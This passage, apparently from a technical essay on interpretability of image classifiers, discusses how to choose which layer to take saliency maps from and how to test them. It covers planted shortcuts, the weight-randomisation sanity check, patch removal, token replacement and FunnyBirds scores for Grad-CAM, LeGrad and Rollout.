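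Shortcuts like this occur in real training data, and Bacha and George created one deliberately. They put a red square in the corner of every training photo of a sheep and trained a model to tell sheep from cows. The model learned to rely on the square and often mistook sheep without it for cows. Grad-CAM's map for one such mistake mainly highlighted the sheep. The map is good by the standard of human outlines, but it doesn't reveal the cause of the error, and no map of that photo could have highlighted the missing square. In a photo with the square, choosing a layer by how well its map matches the sheep's outline would favour a map that ignored the shortcut.

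The rule therefore tends to hide the errors that explanations are supposed to expose. People may not notice, because they find a plausible map convincing. Williamson and colleagues cite a user study, HIVE, in which visual explanations increased people's trust even when the model was wrong.

In real comparisons, too, the best layers depend on the test used. LeGrad and BiCAM each scored best with one number of layers on removal tests and another on localisation tests.

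A planted shortcut can be a better standard, because the researcher knows what the model learned to use. In a further experiment, Bacha and George varied the share of dog photos with a coloured square in a small training set. As the share rose, the model relied more on the square, and more of the brightest pixels in their maps fell on it. A researcher could choose the layer whose maps best track such a change. But a coloured square is a simple, local feature, so the layer that shows it best may not be the best one for showing a dog.

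### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a trained model should change if the model's weights become random. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, tests this by replacing the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the last layer towards the input, and recomputing the map after each step. Some popular methods produced similar maps even after the weights had become random, so those maps could not have been showing what the model had learned.

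To use the randomisation test on a map from one layer, a researcher needs to know which weights the map depends on. A final-score map at layer 6 of 12 depends on layers 7 to 12, so randomising those layers should change it. LeGrad's map at layer 6 of CLIP is defined without the later layers, so randomising them would leave it unchanged, which isn't a fault. To test LeGrad's map, the researcher would have to randomise layer 6 and the layers before it.

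A map can also keep its shape for a less obvious reason. If only layers 7 to 12 are random, the tokens at layer 6 are still those of the trained model. Grad-CAM gives their channels random weights. Suppose all the tokens on the dog point in a direction d and the background tokens are close to zero. The map's value on the dog is then

ReLU(α · d)

where α is the random set of weights. In about half the runs, α · d is positive and the map outlines the dog perfectly, even though the later layers compute nothing useful. In the other half, the ReLU turns the map blank. A single run could therefore suggest either conclusion, so the test needs many random versions of the model.

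Binder and colleagues, whose maps kept much of their structure after the later layers were randomized, made a similar criticism. They also found that noise lowers similarity scores, which can make a noisy map appear highly sensitive to the model.

The randomisation test can therefore rule out a map that doesn't depend on the model, but it can't identify the best layer. Bacha and George used it in this limited way, choosing their measure of alignment partly because earlier work had found that it passed the test and met two other minimum requirements.

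### Removing patches or replacing tokens

Covering the patches that a map rates highest is a better basis for choosing a layer than outlines drawn by people, because it tests the map against the model's own behaviour. The result can depend on what covers the patches. Elisha and colleagues tried a black fill, two kinds of noise, blur and pieces of other photos, and their comparison of methods barely changed. But Jia and colleagues' ranking of network types reversed when they used blur instead of zeros. Because the effect is hard to predict, a ranking of layers should hold for at least two kinds of fill.

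FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds, avoids unnatural gaps because researchers can remove a beak or a tail from the scene and produce a complete image without it. Bousselham and colleagues report six FunnyBirds scores for a ViT-B/16, and two of the tests behind them are relevant to the choice of layer. The first compares the importance a map assigns to each part with the fall in the model's score when that part is missing. The second checks whether the map shifts to the right parts when the target class changes, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

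| Method | Removing one part | Changing the target class |
|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Rollout | 0.76 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.48 |

Rollout gives the same map for every class, so it can't pass the second test, but it nearly matches LeGrad on the first, the removal test. A researcher who used only the removal test could therefore choose a layer whose maps are the same for "dog" and "cat". The birds are also much simpler than photos, with only five parts each.

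Testing a map by removing parts of the image also causes problems at deep layers, where tokens no longer describe only their own patch. In the earlier example with three patches, the object's content moves to the sky's token, and the correct map after that step is (1, 1, 3). Covering the sky in the photo leaves the score at 5, because the sky patch contained nothing originally, so the correct map fails the test. Setting the sky's token to zero after the step lowers the score from 5 to 2, which matches the map's value of 3 for the sky.

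To test a final-score map at layer 10 of 12 more fairly, a researcher can replace the highest-rated tokens at that layer with an average token, run layers 11 and 12, and record the score. Replacing tokens in random order gives a baseline. Repeating the test at each layer checks every map against the tokens it describes.

This comes closest to testing what a final-score map is meant to show. But as with disabling an attention head, the change itself can cause damage, and copies of the information elsewhere can hide a real effect. A successful test shows that the later layers use a token, but not which part of the photo the token's content came from or where the model formed the concept.

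### Do different layers answer different questions?

One could object that maps from different layers can disagree and still both be correct, because they measure different things. A final-score map at layer 3 of 12 shows how the score depends on the tokens at layer 3, and the map at layer 10 shows how it depends on the tokens at layer 10. Wall and colleagues take a similar view of their taxonomy, which describes the available choices without naming a correct one.

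The objection is mathematically correct. In the three-patch example, both maps are exact even though they highlight opposite ends of the image. The maps from the two layers of DenseNet-201 can also differ legitimately, because one covers 32 channels and the other 1,920. Such differences are not always errors, and averaging the maps to remove them would be a mistake.

But most papers make broader claims than the objection allows. For example, "the model recognised the dog by its ears" is a claim about the photo and the whole model, not just about how the score depends on a token at layer 10. If the ears are bright only at layer 10, that claim needs further evidence, such as a test showing that covering the ears lowers the score. Similarly, Williamson and colleagues' result for the last convolution doesn't show that Grad-CAM is sensitive to the class throughout DenseNet-201.

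The objection also holds only for maps that correctly measure something well defined. At the output of layer 12 in a standard vision transformer, for instance, the score doesn't depend on the patch tokens, so the map weighted by the [CLS] gradient can't show how it depends on them. If measuring different things could excuse any disagreement between maps, no map could ever be wrong. Each map therefore has to pass a test suited to what it is meant to measure, such as replacing the tokens at its layer.

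A researcher who relies on the objection has to state the question precisely. Wall and colleagues ask researchers to specify the tensor, the layer, the score, how they treat heads and tokens, and how they map the values back to the image grid. A description might read: "Grad-CAM on the normalised input to layer 10 of 12, for CLIP's raw score for 'a photo of a dog', with gradients averaged over the 196 patch tokens." The researcher should also state how many layers they tried, how they chose this one, and which photos they used to choose it. With these details, others can reproduce the map and judge the choice of layer, but the map can still be unfaithful.

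How much the layer typically matters is still uncertain. Wall and colleagues used one photo to show that the maps can vary widely, and ConEx's three-layer comparison involved concept vectors. Measuring the effect directly would require computing every version of the map for a large set of photos, then calculating how much of the variation comes from the layer, tensor, weighting, prompt and photo. If changing the layer altered the maps more than replacing "dog" with "cat" did, a single map would be weak evidence about dogs.
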